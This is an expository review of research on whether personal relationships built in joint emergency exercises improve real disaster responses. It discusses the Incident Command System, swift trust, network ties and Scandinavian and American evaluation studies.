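# Relationships formed in emergency exercises and their use in real emergencies

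## What joint exercises leave behind: plans, practice and relationships

In an emergency exercise, people rehearse their response to an invented emergency, such as a flood, a chemical leak or an outbreak of disease. In a joint exercise, several organizations rehearse together, typically a mix of fire and police departments, hospitals, public health agencies, utilities and the military. These exercises usually aim to test a plan and give staff practice. Participants also meet one another, and many emergency managers believe that these acquaintances help more in a later emergency than the plan does.

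The belief is hard to check because an exercise does several things at once. Suppose a fire chief and a hospital's emergency coordinator take part in a flood exercise in spring, and their organizations handle a real flood well in autumn. Everyone may have recently read a good plan, the crews may have been faster at tasks they had just practised, or the chief may have had the coordinator's mobile number and used it. Someone who knows only that the exercise took place and the response went well cannot tell which of these helped, or whether the two organizations would have done just as well without the exercise.

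### Kinds of exercise

Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, divide exercises into discussion-based and operations-based ones. In a tabletop exercise, the main discussion-based type, a facilitator describes an unfolding emergency and participants talk through what they would do, without deploying anything. In an operations-based exercise, people carry out their tasks in real time. The smallest type is a drill, which covers a single task such as decontaminating a patient. In a functional exercise, command staff make decisions under time pressure, but the movement of crews and equipment is usually imaginary. A full-scale exercise also sends crews and vehicles into the field.

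The form of an exercise affects who gets to know whom. A drill inside one fire station doesn't introduce anyone to new people. In a tabletop exercise, senior people from several agencies can talk for hours, but the ambulance crews and police officers who would meet at the scene probably don't take part.

Tabletop exercises dominate the research that Chambers and colleagues reviewed. Ten of their 15 studies described and evaluated a single exercise, mostly through participants' questionnaires and the organizers' own reflections. Such studies can record what people thought of the exercise. The reviewers called the research on whether exercises improve performance in real emergencies "underdeveloped", with only a few studies, mainly from healthcare and first responders, supporting the claim that they do.

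### Where the idea came from

The academic version of the belief came from the Disaster Research Center, a group of sociologists then at Ohio State University who had studied more than 100 community disasters in seven years. Drawing on that fieldwork, Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) told American civil defence officials in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* that planning is a continuous process and does not end with the written plan, which is only a small part of it. They did not regard a plan as realistic until people had exercised it.

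Their argument had little to do with people getting to know one another, though. None of their eight principles of planning is about this. The closest is that planning is partly education, in which the planner teaches groups in the community what their roles will be.

*Disaster Response* (1989), by the emergency physician Auf der Heide, explicitly discusses relationships. It summarizes the research for people who run emergency services. The Disaster Research Center had studied 29 mass-casualty disasters, and in most of them responders did not follow their plan to any great extent. Auf der Heide argued that the process of planning often matters more than the plan. People accept a plan more readily if they helped to write it, and they make personal contacts while planning. Several researchers had observed smoother operations where representatives of emergency organizations had been in contact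 beforehand, and he thought organizations were more likely to work together when the contact was "not with total strangers".

In the same passage he added that planners learn what other people and organizations do in a disaster. This benefit is separate from forming relationships, since a fire chief can know what the Red Cross provides without knowing anyone who works there, but writers on exercises often treat the two as one.

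In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, Quarantelli (1994) later divided the planning process into eleven activities. Drawing up plans is only one of them, and others include drills, mutual aid agreements and "informal linkages" between groups.

*'Trading business cards' before a disaster*, an article archived online by October 2012, describes a joint exercise involving the Florida and Georgia National Guards, the Marine Corps, a sheriff's office and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Gene Redding of the Florida Guard cited what he called a saying in the response community: "You don't want to trade business cards on the scene" of a real incident. The saying is still in use. In a National Guard account of a workshop with state emergency managers, a participant hoped that the first exchange of cards would not take place "on the edge of a collapsed bridge".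 FEMA gives businesses the same advice in *Do you know who to contact on a gray sky day?*, urging them to build their contacts on "blue sky days".

These statements are good evidence that the belief is widespread but weak evidence that it is true, because the speakers were predicting what would help them, often during the event they were praising. Testimony given after real emergencies, such as the 2007 bridge collapse in Minneapolis, is stronger evidence.

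### The Incident Command System

Firefighters in California approached the same problem differently, by standardizing the organization that strangers would have to join. After a series of devastating wildland fires, federal, state and local fire agencies in Southern California began a joint project called FIRESCOPE in 1972, with money from Congress. The project produced the Incident Command System, a standard command structure with fixed roles that lets responders from different organizations work under one chain of command. An incident commander oversees sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each person reports to one supervisor, and the commander adds positions as the emergency grows.

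When several agencies share responsibility for an incident, they can form a unified command, in which their commanders lead jointly. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Introduction to Unified Command for All-Hazard Incidents* trains officers to do this through common objectives and a single action plan. FEMA's *Unified Command Case Study* describes an incident in which the agencies failed to work this way. The police department called in a helicopter, which arrived without the incident commander's knowledge. Police and firefighters eventually swapped radios so each could hear the other's traffic, and began meeting face to face every hour. This helped somewhat, but miscommunication continued.

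American officials have put great faith in the system. *Lessons We Don't Learn* quotes the 9/11 Commission's recommendation that emergency agencies nationwide adopt it. The paper also quotes an official account of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, where the command post had three locations within the first few hours. Yet Moynihan, in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that responders did not use the system successfully in Katrina, and that none of the later official reviews questioned its basic wisdom.

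The system offers a way for people to work together without knowing one another. A logistics chief from another state can step into the job because the job is the same everywhere, and colleagues may trust the role before they know the person. If that works well enough, it should make little difference whether the two sides have met. The history of FIRESCOPE is not a clear test of this, because the people who designed the common structure were also getting to know one another as they worked. According to Auf der Heide, the agencies planned through four tiers of joint bodies, from a board of agency directors down to groups of specialists in subjects such as training and communications.

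Some practitioners remember personal relationships as a way around the formal system. A columnist in Government Technology recalled that emergency managers could count on quick help by phoning people they knew, instead of leaving a request in an in-box at another level of government. "I'm not saying that it was right, but it did work," the columnist wrote.

### Ties and response networks

Researchers usually test such recollections by drawing a network. A tie is a working relationship between two people or two organizations. A pre-existing tie existed before the emergency, whatever its origin, and activation means using it during the emergency. The response network is the people or organizations that respond and the ties between them. The prescribed network is the organizations and links that a written plan calls for.

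Suppose a town's plan says the fire department should order buses for an evacuation, but the department has never dealt with the bus company. The fire chief met the hospital's coordinator at a tabletop exercise, and the hospital hires the bus company every week to move patients. When a chemical fire threatens the hospital, the chief calls the coordinator, the coordinator calls the bus company, and the buses come. The responders have used two existing ties, but not the link in the plan between the fire department and the bus company. A researcher who later asks everyone, "Had you worked with them before?" will get a yes for both ties, although only one came from an exercise.

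The example also leaves unclear whether the relationship is between the fire department and the hospital or just between the chief and the coordinator. *Perspectives of Community- and Faith-Based Organizations about Partnering with Local Health Departments*, an interview study, concludes that good relations between organizations depend on relations between the people who represent them. If so, a tie between two organizations can weaken when one person changes jobs. Familiarity, meaning how well two responders knew each other beforehand, also ranges from one afternoon at the same table to ten years of shared shifts.

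There is more than one network to measure. Skertich (2008), in *Action and Information Networks in Disaster Management*, distinguished the network that planners had laid out from the ones that disaster managers reported, perceived and wanted.

Real response networks are far larger than three organizations. Quarantelli cites a Canadian team that identified 346 organizations at a fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990. Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Crises Collaboratively*, cite counts of 580 for hurricanes Katrina and Rita and 1,607 for the 9/11 attacks. Among *n* organizations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the little town above has 3 and the Nanticoke fire had 59,685. Most of those pairs have no need to talk, but no programme of exercises could introduce all the ones that might, and Quarantelli thought that even a moderate disaster forces dozens of unfamiliar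 organizations to work together. Relationships from exercises can matter only if they happen to link some of the organizations that need to work together.

### Three steps, and the other explanations

For the emergency managers' belief to be true, three things have to hold:

1. Exercises create ties that the participants did not already have.
2. Responders activate those ties in a real emergency.
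3. Activating them improves the response.

Researchers often assume that exercises create ties. *Organizational Changes Needed in Disasters and Public Health Emergencies* reports that most of the hospital managers interviewed believed organizations need exercises to get to know each other, but this is an opinion, not a count of new contacts. Network studies seldom fill the gap because most measure pre-existing ties regardless of how they formed. *Learning and Collaboration during Crisis* cites earlier research in which working together built relationships and trust in both drills and real disasters. When a study finds that existing partners cooperated well, their ties may therefore have come from daily work or an earlier disaster rather than from exercises.

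People who are not invited to an exercise also cannot form relationships through it. On 13 January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac in Washington, D.C., and a subway train derailed in the city the same day. The city's fire department and the transit authority had held three joint disaster drills, including one that evacuated 292 subway passengers. But the drills had not included the city's police, the area's hospitals or the suburban rescue units, Auf der Heide reports, citing the federal investigation.

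Whether responders then turn to the people they know is also uncertain. Parker, Nohrstedt and colleagues (2020) say in *Collaborative crisis management* that it is unclear whether a crisis makes organizations rely more on familiar partners or pushes them into new collaborations. Few researchers have studied whether responses improve. Nohrstedt and colleagues reviewed 74 articles on collaboration in crises and, according to their chart, classed 16 as mainly about outcomes, though their text gives a lower share, 14 percent. Far more articles dealt with how organizations collaborated.

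Meanwhile there are other ways to explain why organizations that exercise together might respond well.

The plan itself may explain why a response succeeds. In 1979 a train derailment in Mississauga, Ontario, released chlorine and forced 220,000 people to evacuate. Auf der Heide attributes the evacuation's success to the planning, training and experience of the local police, whose officers had to know the plan to pass their promotion exams.

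Joint exercises may also leave behind individual skill, which people can gain without meeting anyone new. Ambulance crews in Sacramento County, California, assigned every patient a triage category (a rating of how urgently the patient needs care) on ordinary days, so that they and the hospital staff would know the system when a disaster came.

Equipment can matter just as much. When the walkways of a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, responders did not have the triage tags that the city's plan required. A good exercise might have exposed the shortage, and the tags would have been useful even to responders who had never met.

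In all three cases an exercise can help, but not through relationships. If the benefit comes mainly from skill, each organization can train alone, and if it comes mainly from the plan, staff can study that and sit an exam. The case for bringing the same people back together every year is strong only if relationships matter.

Exercises might change nothing and merely attract organizations that already cooperate. Xiang, in a dissertation on how American public transit agencies coordinate with other organizations before extreme weather, found signs that managers' commitment was important. Committed managers probably also buy better radios, keep their plans current and return phone calls. Their agencies would then take part in more exercises and respond better, so a survey comparing them with less active agencies would show an apparent benefit from exercises even if there were none.

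## Why knowing someone beforehand might help, and why it might not be needed

Already knowing the people they talk to in an emergency could help an emergency manager in at least five ways. Some of these require only a phone number, while others take years of working together, which an annual exercise can't provide.

### How acquaintance could help

The simplest benefit of knowing someone beforehand is that it takes less time to find the right person. Suppose a tanker lorry overturns at night and leaks solvent into a river, and the water company has to close its intake downstream. An incident commander who has the company's night manager's number can call directly, while one who doesn't has to start with the public switchboard and a recorded message. If this is the only benefit, it should disappear within hours, once everyone has found each other. An up-to-date telephone list would then work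 almost as well as an exercise and cost far less.

People who have worked together also learn who knows what. Psychologists call this transactive memory, which Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe as a shared division of the mental work of storing, finding and passing on information. The idea began as an account of couples, in which one partner remembers birthdays, the other remembers when the car needs a service, and each knows what to ask the other. Wegner, who proposed the idea, wrote that group members have to learn who knows what, decide who will remember each new item, and plan how to find it again.

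During a flood, a county might need to evacuate everyone who depends on oxygen at home. Under the plan, the emergency manager should ask the health department, but she remembers from a tabletop exercise that a dispatcher at the ambulance service keeps the current list. Her knowledge is more specific than the general knowledge of other organizations that Auf der Heide counted among the benefits of planning, and it goes out of date when the dispatcher retires. If transactive memory (knowing who knows what) matters, responders who know each other should send fewer requests to the wrong place, especially when they need something nobody foresaw. *Coordinating Expertise Among Emergent Groups Responding to Disasters* deals with the impromptu groups that often form when plans break down, which can include relief organizations, companies and private citizens. Such groups have to work out who knows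 what during the disaster.

When people already trust each other, they can act on a request before the paperwork is done. Suppose a hospital's generator fails in an ice storm and the electricity company has a mobile one. Normally someone has to sign a form about who pays for damage before the company lends it. If the company's operations manager has dealt with the hospital's engineer for years, she may send the generator on his word and sort out the form the next week.

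The sociologist Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, explained why this sort of history matters so much in business. People rely on someone's general reputation only when they have nothing better. They prefer the word of a trusted informant who has dealt with that person, and they prefer their own past dealings to either. Information from one's own dealings takes little effort to get, and it is more detailed and reliable. A partner who wants more business has a financial reason to behave well, and a long business relationship often becomes a social one in which both sides expect honesty.

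A single exercise builds little trust. An operations manager who lends an engineer an imaginary generator risks nothing and doesn't learn whether the engineer would return a real one on time. If relationships help because of trust, those formed in daily work should help more than those formed in exercises. They should also help mainly with requests where the giver could lose something. If a mutual aid agreement already settles who pays, it should hardly matter whether the two people have met.

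Granovetter's own emergency example is a burning theatre. Everyone would be better off if they all walked to the door, but it is rational for each person to run because nobody can guarantee that the others will walk. He pointed out that families in burning houses do not trample one another, because each member trusts the others. Two counties have the same problem as the theatre crowd if each holds back its spare ambulances in case the other does too.

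Messages may also be easier to interpret when one knows the sender's habits. In August 2006, a forest fire near Bodträskfors in northern Sweden escaped just as firefighters seemed to be getting it under control. Lundberg, Törnqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani recount in *Establishing conversation spaces in hastily formed networks* that the incident commander, who was about 60 kilometres away, ordered the crew to "complete the mission". A firefighter at the scene remembered that the flames stretched five or six hundred metres in each direction and that the crew had 800 litres of water and "a garden hose" to fight them. The crew could not convey this by voice.

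A commander who knew that the crew's leader never exaggerated might have understood the leader's message sooner. But experience was part of the problem at Bodträskfors, because the rescue service had put out many fires in the preceding weeks and the commander assumed this one was similar. If familiarity helps people interpret messages, people who have worked together under pressure should misunderstand each other less often than people who have only met, especially when they can communicate only by radio.

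Finally, an acquaintance can lead to people one doesn't know. A sheriff who needs Vietnamese interpreters for a shelter may not know any, but the school superintendent he met at an exercise employs three. In *Patterns of preference and practice*, Faas, Velez and colleagues call people like the superintendent bridging actors because they connect parts of a network that might otherwise have no link. Granovetter (2005) noted that such people can gain an advantage when they are the only link between two groups. In an emergency, depending on a single link is also dangerous because the two groups lose contact if that person is unavailable.

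One objection is that no programme of exercises could introduce all the organizations that might need one another. Shared contacts partly solve this problem, because organizations that have never met can reach each other through a third. If one of the 346 organizations at the Nanticoke fire had known the other 345, any two could have reached each other in at most two calls. If responders use relationships in this way, researchers who count only direct ties will underestimate the value of those relationships.

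### Embeddedness

Granovetter argued more broadly that economic behaviour is embedded in ongoing social relations, and that analysing it as the work of independent individuals leads to misunderstanding. He thought most theories made one of two opposite mistakes. In "undersocialized" theories, people pursue their own interests and only contracts and authority keep them from cheating. In "oversocialized" theories, people have absorbed society's rules so fully that they follow them automatically. Both leave out the history between two particular people.

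Granovetter objected to explaining behaviour by named roles, as if every worker and supervisor dealt with each other in the same way. The Incident Command System, with its standard jobs, depends on something close to that assumption. Granovetter accepted that a general sense of decency sometimes governs dealings between strangers, as when an economist leaves a tip in a roadside restaurant far from home. He doubted that people would still act this way if it required a large sacrifice, as it can in an emergency.

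In *Communication under Fire*, Nowell and Steelman (2015) have since distinguished two kinds of embeddedness among emergency responders. Relational embeddedness is how familiar two responders were before the incident, and institutional embeddedness is their shared affiliations and common roles. A fire captain and a Red Cross shelter manager who have opened shelters together for ten years have relational embeddedness but little institutional embeddedness, while the reverse is true of two fire captains from different states who have never met. Their data from three American wildfires suggest that both kinds matter and that familiarity matters more.

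Two friends in the same fire service know each other and have common roles, so their good cooperation doesn't show which of these helped. The distinction also matters for training, because an exercise can introduce two captains to each other, while a standard course can give them common roles even if they never meet.

### Swift trust

Members of temporary groups have no time to build a history together. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues argued in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996) that these members instead make quick judgements from whatever information is available. For example, an anaesthetist in a field hospital after an earthquake can't spend six months finding out whether the surgeon who flew in that morning is competent, so she trusts him with the patient because of his role.

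*How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2021) describes several proposed sources of trust between people who don't know each other. People's roles make them predictable. Someone may also be trusted because of their profession or a qualification from a known institution. Under time pressure, people rely on their general tendency to trust others as well. Meyerson and colleagues argue that members of temporary groups often act as if they already trust one another, and that this can create real trust.

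On this theory, confusion about roles is more dangerous than not knowing each other. According to Kroeger and colleagues, some later researchers have argued that too much personal interaction can undermine swift trust. Others recommend giving people meaningful tasks early, so that colleagues can see whether they are good at their jobs. That could happen either in an exercise or in the first hour of a real emergency.

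Swift trust still depends partly on relationships. Meyerson and colleagues also cited reputation as a basis for it. In a small profession, a surgeon who behaves badly will meet the same colleagues again, or people who have heard from them. This resembles Granovetter's argument and suggests that swift trust should work better among a few hundred disaster surgeons than between a surgeon and a passing lorry driver.

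The evidence that strangers trust one another in this way is mixed. Kroeger and colleagues surveyed 172 project managers and found that the team's composition had the strongest effects on trust. Reputation and institutional information had much weaker effects, and what people did to encourage trust made little difference, which counts against the idea that acting as if trust existed helps create it. For *Role Clarity, Swift Trust and Multi-Agency Coordination*, Curnin, Owen and colleagues interviewed 32 liaison officers in three Australian emergency operations centres and identified clear roles as important to forming temporary organizations. The setting is relevant, but the interviews can't show whether the officers would have done better with people they knew.

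*Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* describes swift trust as "very fragile and temporal" in teams whose members were far apart and communicated only by computer. Responders in the same room can maintain trust more easily. But if swift trust is fragile in their case too, strangers might work together as well as acquaintances at the start of an emergency, but less well after the first serious mistake.

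### Coordination by role

Swift trust explains why strangers might be willing to rely on one another, and role-based coordination explains how they could know what to do. The argument for role-based coordination usually concerns fire departments that use the Incident Command System. It is that a standard structure can be flexible if everyone knows how to change it, contrary to the common view that bureaucracy makes organizations rigid.

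At a warehouse fire, the captain of the first engine to arrive is in charge of the whole response. When a battalion chief arrives, the captain briefs her, she takes command, and he runs the crews on one side of the building. She adds a safety officer and a water supply officer as the fire grows. If it reaches a store of pesticides, the hazardous materials specialist may direct part of the operation despite holding a lower rank. Crews can improvise with their tools and methods as long as they stay within the objectives and tell their supervisors. None of this requires the captain and the chief to have met before, but they must use the same words for the same jobs and have the same understanding of the fire, which the briefing is meant to give them.

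The organizational theorist Weick studied Mann Gulch, a 1949 forest fire in Montana that killed 13 firefighters. He described a "virtual role system", in which each person keeps the whole group's roles in mind and can take over any role that someone else leaves. Such a crew does not depend on any one member, so it should be able to keep working after an injury or a change of shift.

The theory works best for people who have learned the same roles. Firefighters, hospital trauma teams and police tactical squads can swap roles because their members share training and often an employer. A bus company's night manager or neighbours who arrive with tractors have probably never heard of a logistics section. Faas and colleagues also point out that local communities sometimes see the Incident Command System as an obstacle to their own efforts, particularly when a management team from elsewhere arrives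 with unusual authority. If shared roles are what matters, most of the trouble should occur between people who have learned the system and people who have not.

### Hastily formed networks

Large disasters bring in many organizations that no single commander controls. In *Nature of Challenge*, the computer scientist Peter Denning writes that he and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School coined the term "hastily formed networks" for these groups in 2004. Lundberg and colleagues summarize his definition: the members have expertise or local responsibility, have not worked together before, and accept no higher authority.

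Denning argues that the quality of the response to the 9/11 attacks, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Hurricane Katrina and the 2005 Kashmir earthquake depended on the network that came together. He does not think planning or new equipment decided it. That is a strong claim to base on four disasters that differed in many other ways. It also only partly supports the case for building relationships in exercises, because a network can work well even if its members did not know each other beforehand.

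Denning calls the place where a hastily formed network operates a conversation space. It consists of the physical means of communication, the people and organizations taking part, and their rules for planning and working together. The P2P Foundation's wiki page *Hastily Formed Networks* quotes a list of skills that members need, including setting up mobile communications, working across agencies and improvising. A relief worker could practise all of these with one set of partners and use them with another. If Denning is right, experience of joining unfamiliar networks should help even someone who knows nobody at the scene.

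At Bodträskfors the network included forestry companies, helicopter services, the armed forces, the Home Guard and firefighters from other parts of Sweden and from Finland. As many as 160 people worked in a 24-hour period. The local rescue service gave the outside firefighters separate areas of forest, where they worked in their usual groups instead of joining local crews. The people Lundberg and colleagues interviewed did not think this separation made particular jobs harder to do. But early on they found it hard to tell what other units were doing, and they felt that everyone was fighting the fire "here and there". Dividing the work had reduced the number of strangers who needed to cooperate, but the units still needed to share information.

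### The costs of personal ties

A commander who calls people she knows will tend to overlook others. For example, the new director of a refugee charity may know which families have no car, but nobody calls her because she arrived in the county after the last exercise. Volunteers who come forward on the day have the same problem. Faas and colleagues cite research in which people in emergencies tended to trust and act on messages from familiar sources, although these were not necessarily the most useful. They also warn that a strong preference for similar people can make it harder to connect different groups.

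Well-known people can also get too many calls. If 40 organizations each call one trusted coordinator for three minutes every hour, the coordinator has two hours of calls to take each hour. The single go-between who could have linked everyone at Nanticoke would have been far more overloaded. Expected go-betweens may also be busy with their own work. Faas and colleagues note that fire services may not have time to coordinate with everyone else while they are fighting the fire.

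People who met at an exercise may not both be on duty when an emergency begins. Suppose a police department and a hospital each run three equal shifts, and one person from each attended last year's exercise. If the two rotas are independent, the chance that both are at work when the emergency begins is one in nine. Either could answer a phone at home, but that is less certain, and the other may not have the number. Sending someone from every shift to the exercise would solve the problem, at least until people changed jobs, but it would take three times as much staff time.

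Personal trust can also do harm. Granovetter warned that it creates opportunities for fraud that would not exist between strangers, and that kickbacks and bid rigging usually involve people who already know each other. An official who skips the paperwork for a friend's company during a flood may save a day, but may also waste public money. Even an honest favour can send the spare generator to the hospital whose engineer called first, when another hospital needs it more.

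### Observations that would separate the theories

The best comparison is between pairs of responders in the same emergency who differ only in whether they know each other. Two fire captains with the same training should cooperate better when they know each other if relationships matter in their own right, but no better if common roles are enough. The same comparison can be made for pairs of a fire captain and a bus manager, who lack common roles. If knowing each other mainly makes up for that lack, it should help these pairs a great deal and the pairs of captains hardly at all.

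Role theories best explain cooperation when a request is routine and clearly part of somebody's job. A request that is risky for the person granting it, or that falls outside every job description, is a better test of personal trust. Timing can also separate the explanations. A benefit from having the right phone number should fade as the emergency goes on, while a benefit from trust may appear only after something has gone wrong.

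Shift changes come close to a natural experiment. Suppose a hospital coordinator who knows the fire department's staff goes home, and an equally qualified colleague who doesn't know them takes over the same role. If the fire department's requests then take longer or lead to more misunderstandings, relationships probably matter, provided that the handover was good and the emergency had not become harder.

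Comparing calls between acquaintances with calls between strangers would provide only weak evidence about whether familiarity helps. People may call a stranger only after everyone they know has failed to help, so the calls to strangers would involve the hardest problems and go worse even if familiarity had no effect. A researcher could avoid this by randomly assigning people to train either with their future partners or with others in the same roles, then giving everyone the same emergency. Both groups would have had the same practice, so any advantage for those who trained with their partners would have to come from knowing each other.

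## Whether exercises create relationships and how long these last

For an exercise to create a relationship that helps in an emergency, two people must get to know each other, remember each other and still hold their jobs when the emergency comes. Researchers have often asked participants what they thought of an exercise, but have seldom asked whom they knew before it or whom they phoned a year later.

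### What participants report

Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran 31 exercises with state and local health departments in 13 American states between 2003 and 2006, which they describe in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007). Most scenarios began with one or more unexplained cases of disease, which turned out to be smallpox, plague, botulism or something similar. Each exercise lasted two to eight hours and had between 5 and 44 participants, with an average of about 17. Some of the exercises were meant to build relationships, others to train staff or evaluate the department.

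Each exercise ended with a discussion of the group's performance, and participants filled in a form about what they had learned. The results do show strong relationships, but mostly ones the departments already had. For example, epidemiologists often worked well with infection-control staff in hospitals, and some coastal health departments worked easily with the emergency services because they had prepared for hurricanes together. Dausey and colleagues never exercised with the same department twice, so they could not tell whether new relationships formed or lasted.

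The exercises were better at revealing missing relationships than at creating them. Many departments had no reliable way to reach doctors outside hospitals. Few had good contacts among the leaders of vulnerable communities, though police and ambulance staff at the same exercise sometimes knew those leaders better. Discovering a gap in a tabletop exercise does not ensure that officials will later meet the people they need to know. Departments fairly consistently identified gaps that they had already found in earlier exercises or real events and had not fixed, partly for lack of time.

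Dausey and Moore (2014), in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, report on 12 influenza exercises held in Asia, the Middle East and Africa between 2006 and 2008, with 558 participants. All participants filled in an evaluation form before leaving the room. In six exercises the form included five rating questions, none of which was about relationships. At least 86 percent of participants rated the exercise as good or excellent in five of those six, and 59 percent did in the other, a regional exercise in the Middle East.

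Relationships came up only in the written comments from the other six exercises. Participants listed team building and regional cooperation among the benefits, and said they should communicate with partners more often and keep meeting. The forms could not show whether anyone did so. The countries had also belonged to regional disease surveillance networks before the exercises, so some participants may have known one another already. Dausey and Moore interviewed some of the health leaders in January 2013, more than four years after the last exercise, but asked about their countries' follow-up and exercise programmes, not about who had stayed in touch.

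Scandinavian researchers have used a more standardized questionnaire, in which participants rate statements about an exercise from 1 to 5. In *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, Carlström, Berlin and colleagues combined the answers of 477 people who took part in full-scale exercises in Norway and Sweden, including a school fire, a ferry accident and an oil spill. The average was 3.54 for learning and 3.64 for usefulness in real emergencies. Most respondents said they had learned something new about the other organizations. They also thought the exercises were more valuable to commanders than to crews in the field.

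These scores are modest, a little over halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Response rates varied from 17 to 95 percent between exercises, and people who found an exercise pointless may have been less likely to answer. People can also learn about another organization without forming a tie with someone in it.

Roud, Gausdal and colleagues (2020) surveyed 173 full-time emergency management staff in Norway and Canada for *Outcome of collaborative emergency exercises*, adding questions about trust. The respondents thought highly of both tabletop and full-scale exercises but believed they learned more from full-scale ones. Perceived effects on collaboration and trust were also more closely related for full-scale exercises. This could mean that people come to trust each other by doing real tasks together. But each respondent rated both effects, and someone who enjoyed an exercise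 might rate everything about it highly.

Perry's 2004 research on American exercises, summarized by Carlström and colleagues, comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. Before the exercises, police officers had little confidence in how the fire departments organized themselves, and ambulance staff had only a vague idea of how the police were managed. The officers' confidence and the ambulance staff's understanding both improved afterward. An older paper, *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, examined how two exercises affected emergency responders' views of teamwork and of how effective their response network was. Both studies deal with what responders thought of other organizations or of the network as a whole, so neither shows that individual responders formed relationships with people in other organizations.

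None of these studies included a count of participants' ties both before and some months after an exercise. Judging by Chambers and colleagues' descriptions, neither did any of the 15 studies of public health exercises they reviewed.

### Why a good day is weak evidence

Chambers and colleagues mention the Kirkpatrick model, which sorts the effects of training into four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. A fire captain who enjoyed meeting a hospital coordinator at an exercise has had a reaction. If he can later say what she does and how to reach her, he has learned something. Phoning her about a real problem is behaviour, and the result might be that patients reach the right hospital sooner. A form that participants fill in before going home can record reactions and a little learning, but not behaviour, because they have not yet had a reason to phone each other.

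People also fill in such forms when they are tired and pleased to have finished, often with the organizers still in the room, and this may affect their answers. Someone who praises the "team building" may be thinking of colleagues from the next office. Two old friends who sat together may report excellent relations between their organizations that the exercise did nothing to create. Later surveys avoid some of these problems, and a survey of hospital staff after the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017 at least concerned a real emergency.

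A better study would not be very difficult to run. Before the exercise, each participant would get a list of the others and mark those they could phone directly with an awkward request. They would do this again after six months and after a year, and say how they had come to know each person. A similar group whose exercise was a year later would fill in the same lists, so that new ties from daily work would not be mistaken for an effect of the exercise.

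Studies have already used parts of this design. One study in the review by Chambers and colleagues covered a virtual tabletop exercise about children and smallpox. It surveyed participants before and after the exercise, and again one and six months later. Jung, Song and Park (2019), in *The Dynamics of an Interorganizational Emergency Management Network*, measured ties between organizations in South Korea before and after the typhoons of 2012. They used a statistical model that treats the change between the two measurements as many small decisions by organizations to add, keep or drop a tie. Researchers could apply the same model to ties measured before and after an exercise.

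California would be a good place to test whether exercises create relationships. Every year the state invites all 58 of its operational areas (roughly its counties) to a medical and health exercise, and each area decides whether to exercise alone or with others. Hunter, Yang and colleagues (2012), in *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*, surveyed participants after the 2010 exercise and pointed out that researchers could run randomized trials inside such exercises by varying the scenario or the messages that participants receive. They asked what each agency had done and what had gone wrong with communications. Most complaints were about equipment, especially an online system for reporting the status of hospitals. A page of questions about whom participants could phone would have been easy to add.

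### Working together or side by side

Organizations that take part in the same exercise don't necessarily deal with one another. Researchers spent 96 hours watching 19 full-scale exercises in Sweden between 2007 and 2012, with 50 to 300 participants in each. Police, fire and ambulance crews mostly worked one after another or side by side. They worked closely together only for short periods, for example when cutting people out of wrecked cars.

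In an exercise simulating a fire at the defence headquarters, a police officer struggled to carry a casualty while ambulance and fire crews stood a few metres away. They did not think it was their job to help him, and eventually a civilian observer did. At a simulated ferry fire, police officers watched an understaffed ambulance team carry the injured. One officer later said that police were not used to handling injured people and were afraid of making things worse. The exercise could have dealt with that fear if someone had asked the paramedics to show the police how to lift a stretcher.

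Organizers often tried to force cooperation by making the scenario very complicated. One exercise at a nuclear power plant combined bad weather, technical breakdowns, a traffic accident, a building fire and a release of radioactivity. Participants responded by keeping to colleagues they already knew. Others hardly took part. During a tunnel fire exercise, about a dozen people waited in a car park and never got their turn. Crews rarely had much time to talk afterwards because they had to pack up and eat.

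Some experienced police officers swapped shifts to avoid exercises because, according to an exercise leader, they were afraid of looking weak. If the best-known people in an organization stay away, participants from other organizations will instead meet its newer staff, who may have less authority to help them later.

Berlin and Carlström tested a different format, which they call the three-level collaboration exercise. The organizers build a shortage or imbalance into the scenario so that crews have to take on part of one another's work. If only one ambulance reaches a bus crash, for instance, firefighters and police officers have to look after patients until more ambulances arrive. Participants try several ways of sharing the work and discuss them in a seminar.

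In the combined results of Carlström and colleagues, the 131 people who took part in exercises of this kind rated learning at 3.78 and usefulness at 3.72 on average. If the overall averages give every respondent equal weight, the remaining 346 people averaged about 3.45 and 3.61. The difference in learning is large enough to matter, but the difference in usefulness is small. The comparison was not randomized, the scenarios differed, and Berlin and Carlström were evaluating a format they had an interest in. Even so, the result fits the problems observers had seen in the ordinary exercises.

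Other Scandinavian researchers have come to similar conclusions about design. Sorensen, Carlström and colleagues (2019), in *Old dogs, new tricks?*, concluded that Norwegian exercises paid too little attention to learning how to collaborate. Sjöberg and Inzunza (2022), in *Improving emergency preparedness with a live collaboration exercise model for first responders*, developed a live exercise for this purpose, with careful preparation and structured reflection. The Swedish Defence University's *Leadership and trust crucial for successful crisis exercises* (2025) describes research on joint civilian and military exercises, which found that poor leadership, few chances to exchange knowledge and low psychological safety all hindered cooperation. Psychological safety means that people feel able to ask a basic question or admit a mistake without being humiliated, which helps them learn from colleagues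 in other services.

Discussion alone does not solve the problem. Hedlund and Alvinius studied Swedish civil-military exercises in which participants talked through their roles and responsibilities. Svensson (2024), reporting on their research, concludes that joint exercises of this kind are ineffective.

Dausey and colleagues note that participants in tabletop exercises may hesitate to take risks in front of people from other agencies, and that a facilitator who corrects someone publicly can damage that person's standing. In some of their exercises, the police joined partway through, as they might in a real outbreak. Participants generally disliked this and felt they had lost opportunities to learn and to build a team. Having people join in the order they would in a real emergency makes an exercise more realistic, but those who join late miss the hours when the others get to know one another.

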